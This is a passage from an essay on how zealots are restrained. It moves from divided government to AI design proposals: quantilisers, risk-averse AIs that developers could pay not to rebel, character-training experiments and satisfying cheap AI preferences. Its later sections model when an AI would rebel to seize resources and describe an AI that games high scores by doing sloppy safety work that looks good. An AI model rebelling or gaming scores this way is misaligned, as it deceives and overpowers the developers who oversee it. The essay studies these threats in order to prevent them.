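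So moral uncertainty moderates people only if they combine theories in a suitable way, and philosophers don't agree on what that is. It also can't moderate someone who is certain of a creed, because they give that creed all the weight, and each of these rules for combining theories then recommends whatever the creed does.

### When belief doesn't hold anyone back

Other people can restrain a believer who has no doubts. In *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), James Madison argued that the officials in each branch of the American government should have the means and a personal motive to resist the other branches. This doesn't require any official to be moderate. Some of the French deputies who brought down Robespierre were keen supporters of the Terror who acted to save their own lives.

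If three bodies must approve every purge, and each independently approves half of the proposals, only one in eight passes. If one party controls all three, they vote together and half pass. This is why movements with total aims usually try to take over the courts and the press as well as the government.

Divided power also blocks good proposals. The delays that protect people from zealots can prolong the suffering of people who are already being treated cruelly. If three bodies decide independently and each has an 80% chance of approving a reform, the chance that all three approve it is only 51%. In 1922 the US House of Representatives passed a bill against lynching, but southern senators blocked it with a filibuster. Congress didn't make lynching a federal crime until 2022.

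Smaller organisations also need restraints. *Managing risks while trying to do good*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, suggests that altruists often want to look good as well as do good, so they play down the risks of their own plans. It proposes appointing people to manage those risks and rewarding groups that are open about them. FTX could have benefited from such measures, since many of its companies apparently never held a board meeting.

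The post also warns that risk management can end up being done just for show. A commenter objected that "don't do risky things" easily turns into "don't do things", which gives a veto to anyone who complains. Another pointed out that such checks catch unwanted side effects, but some people see the suffering of heretics as part of the good they are trying to do. A risk officer who shared that belief wouldn't report the suffering as a risk.

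Competing values within one person can limit one another as branches of government do, but only if they still matter as the person's power grows. Concern for anyone who might be in the way can keep mattering, but the linear altruist's ordinary needs could not, because 10 units were enough to meet them.

### Machines that settle for less

Designers of artificial agents can try to build in the moderation that fanatics lack. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the quantiliser, an agent that ranks a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take in the same situation, by how well they serve its goal. It then picks at random from a chosen top fraction, such as the best 1%, instead of searching for the single best action imaginable.

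Restricting the choice in this way makes any remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before, so expected harm can't exceed 1/q times its ordinary level. If people choosing normally would cause a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantiliser with q set to 1% would cause one at most once in 10,000. A maximiser would cause the disaster every time if the action leading to it scored highest.

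The guarantee weakens as the agent gets more ambitious. At a q of 0.01%, it allows one disaster in every 100 decisions. The guarantee also assumes that ordinary behaviour is fairly safe. For example, an agent that imitated the best hundredth of what inquisitors normally do would still burn people. A co-author of a newer proposal wrote in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter that nobody has worked out how to train a quantiliser.

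That newer proposal is Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), in which Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill suggest training AI systems to treat resources as having diminishing returns. Such an AI would take a guaranteed $40 over a 50% chance of $100. If its goals turned out to differ from what its developers intended, they could pay it not to rebel.

In one version, x dollars are worth −e^(−0.01x), which rises toward a ceiling of zero. An AI that values money this way considers a 50% chance of $100 worth about $38. The table compares when this AI and one that values every dollar equally would rebel if success brought $1 trillion and failure brought nothing.

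| Certain payment for cooperating | Risk-averse AI rebels if its chance of success is above | Risk-neutral AI rebels if its chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 63% | 1 in 10 billion |
| $500 | 99.3% | 1 in 2 billion |
| $1,000 | 99.995% | 1 in a billion |

The plan fails if the AI is practically certain to win, because it will no longer see rebellion as a risk and will rebel. The formula also sets no lower limit on utility. This AI would pay up to about $1,540 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $2,000, so someone who could credibly threaten it with losses might be able to make it do a great deal.

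Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested whether training can produce this attitude. They wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", then trained four open-weight models to respond as if they were always given the description. The training covered open-ended decisions about things like personal finance and charity grants, but not the multiple-choice gambles used as the main test.

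The results were mixed but fairly encouraging. When the test format changed, for example from numbers to words like "likely", the best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on the original format. On the two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question in a set of close calls. All four models also developed an unintended stronger preference for immediate rewards.

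In the Gemma models, caution about money carried over well to computing time but only weakly to lives saved. An AI that was careful with its own money but gambled freely with lives would have much the same attitude that Sam Bankman-Fried recommended to altruists. The models were also answering questions about imaginary bank balances, so the experiment can't show what a capable AI would do with a real chance to seize power. In the online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a co-author said he was unsure whether training could make superintelligent systems reliably risk-averse, but thought the chance was high enough to make it worth pursuing as one line of defence.

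A related idea is to give an AI the things it wants that are easy to provide. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that refusing a harmless preference can needlessly turn a cooperative AI into an opponent. The main example is an AI that mostly wants to help but also wants high scores, and so does sloppy safety work that looks good. If its developers gave it high scores some other way, it might do the work properly. The developers would do this only while they hadn't caught the AI behaving dangerously, and only if doing so didn't make it less useful or more ambitious. The post still recommends trying first to keep the AI from developing such motives.

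Yudkowsky and Soares object to this kind of plan on their site, arguing that one insatiable preference would make an AI insatiable overall, however many other preferences it had. A person's desire for oxygen is easy to satisfy, for example, but someone who also wants to improve the world without end is still insatiable.

This is right about what such an AI would want, but its actions also depend on what it could lose. Suppose it values guaranteed high scores at 100 and each extra computer it controls at 1. If a rebellion had a 10% chance of winning 500 computers and the AI would lose the scores if it failed, rebelling would be worth at most 60 on average, so it would do better to cooperate. If it could win a million computers at the same odds, rebelling would be worth about 100,000. Redwood's example is therefore an AI that can't yet plausibly overpower its developers, who would need to discover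 any insatiable preference before it could.
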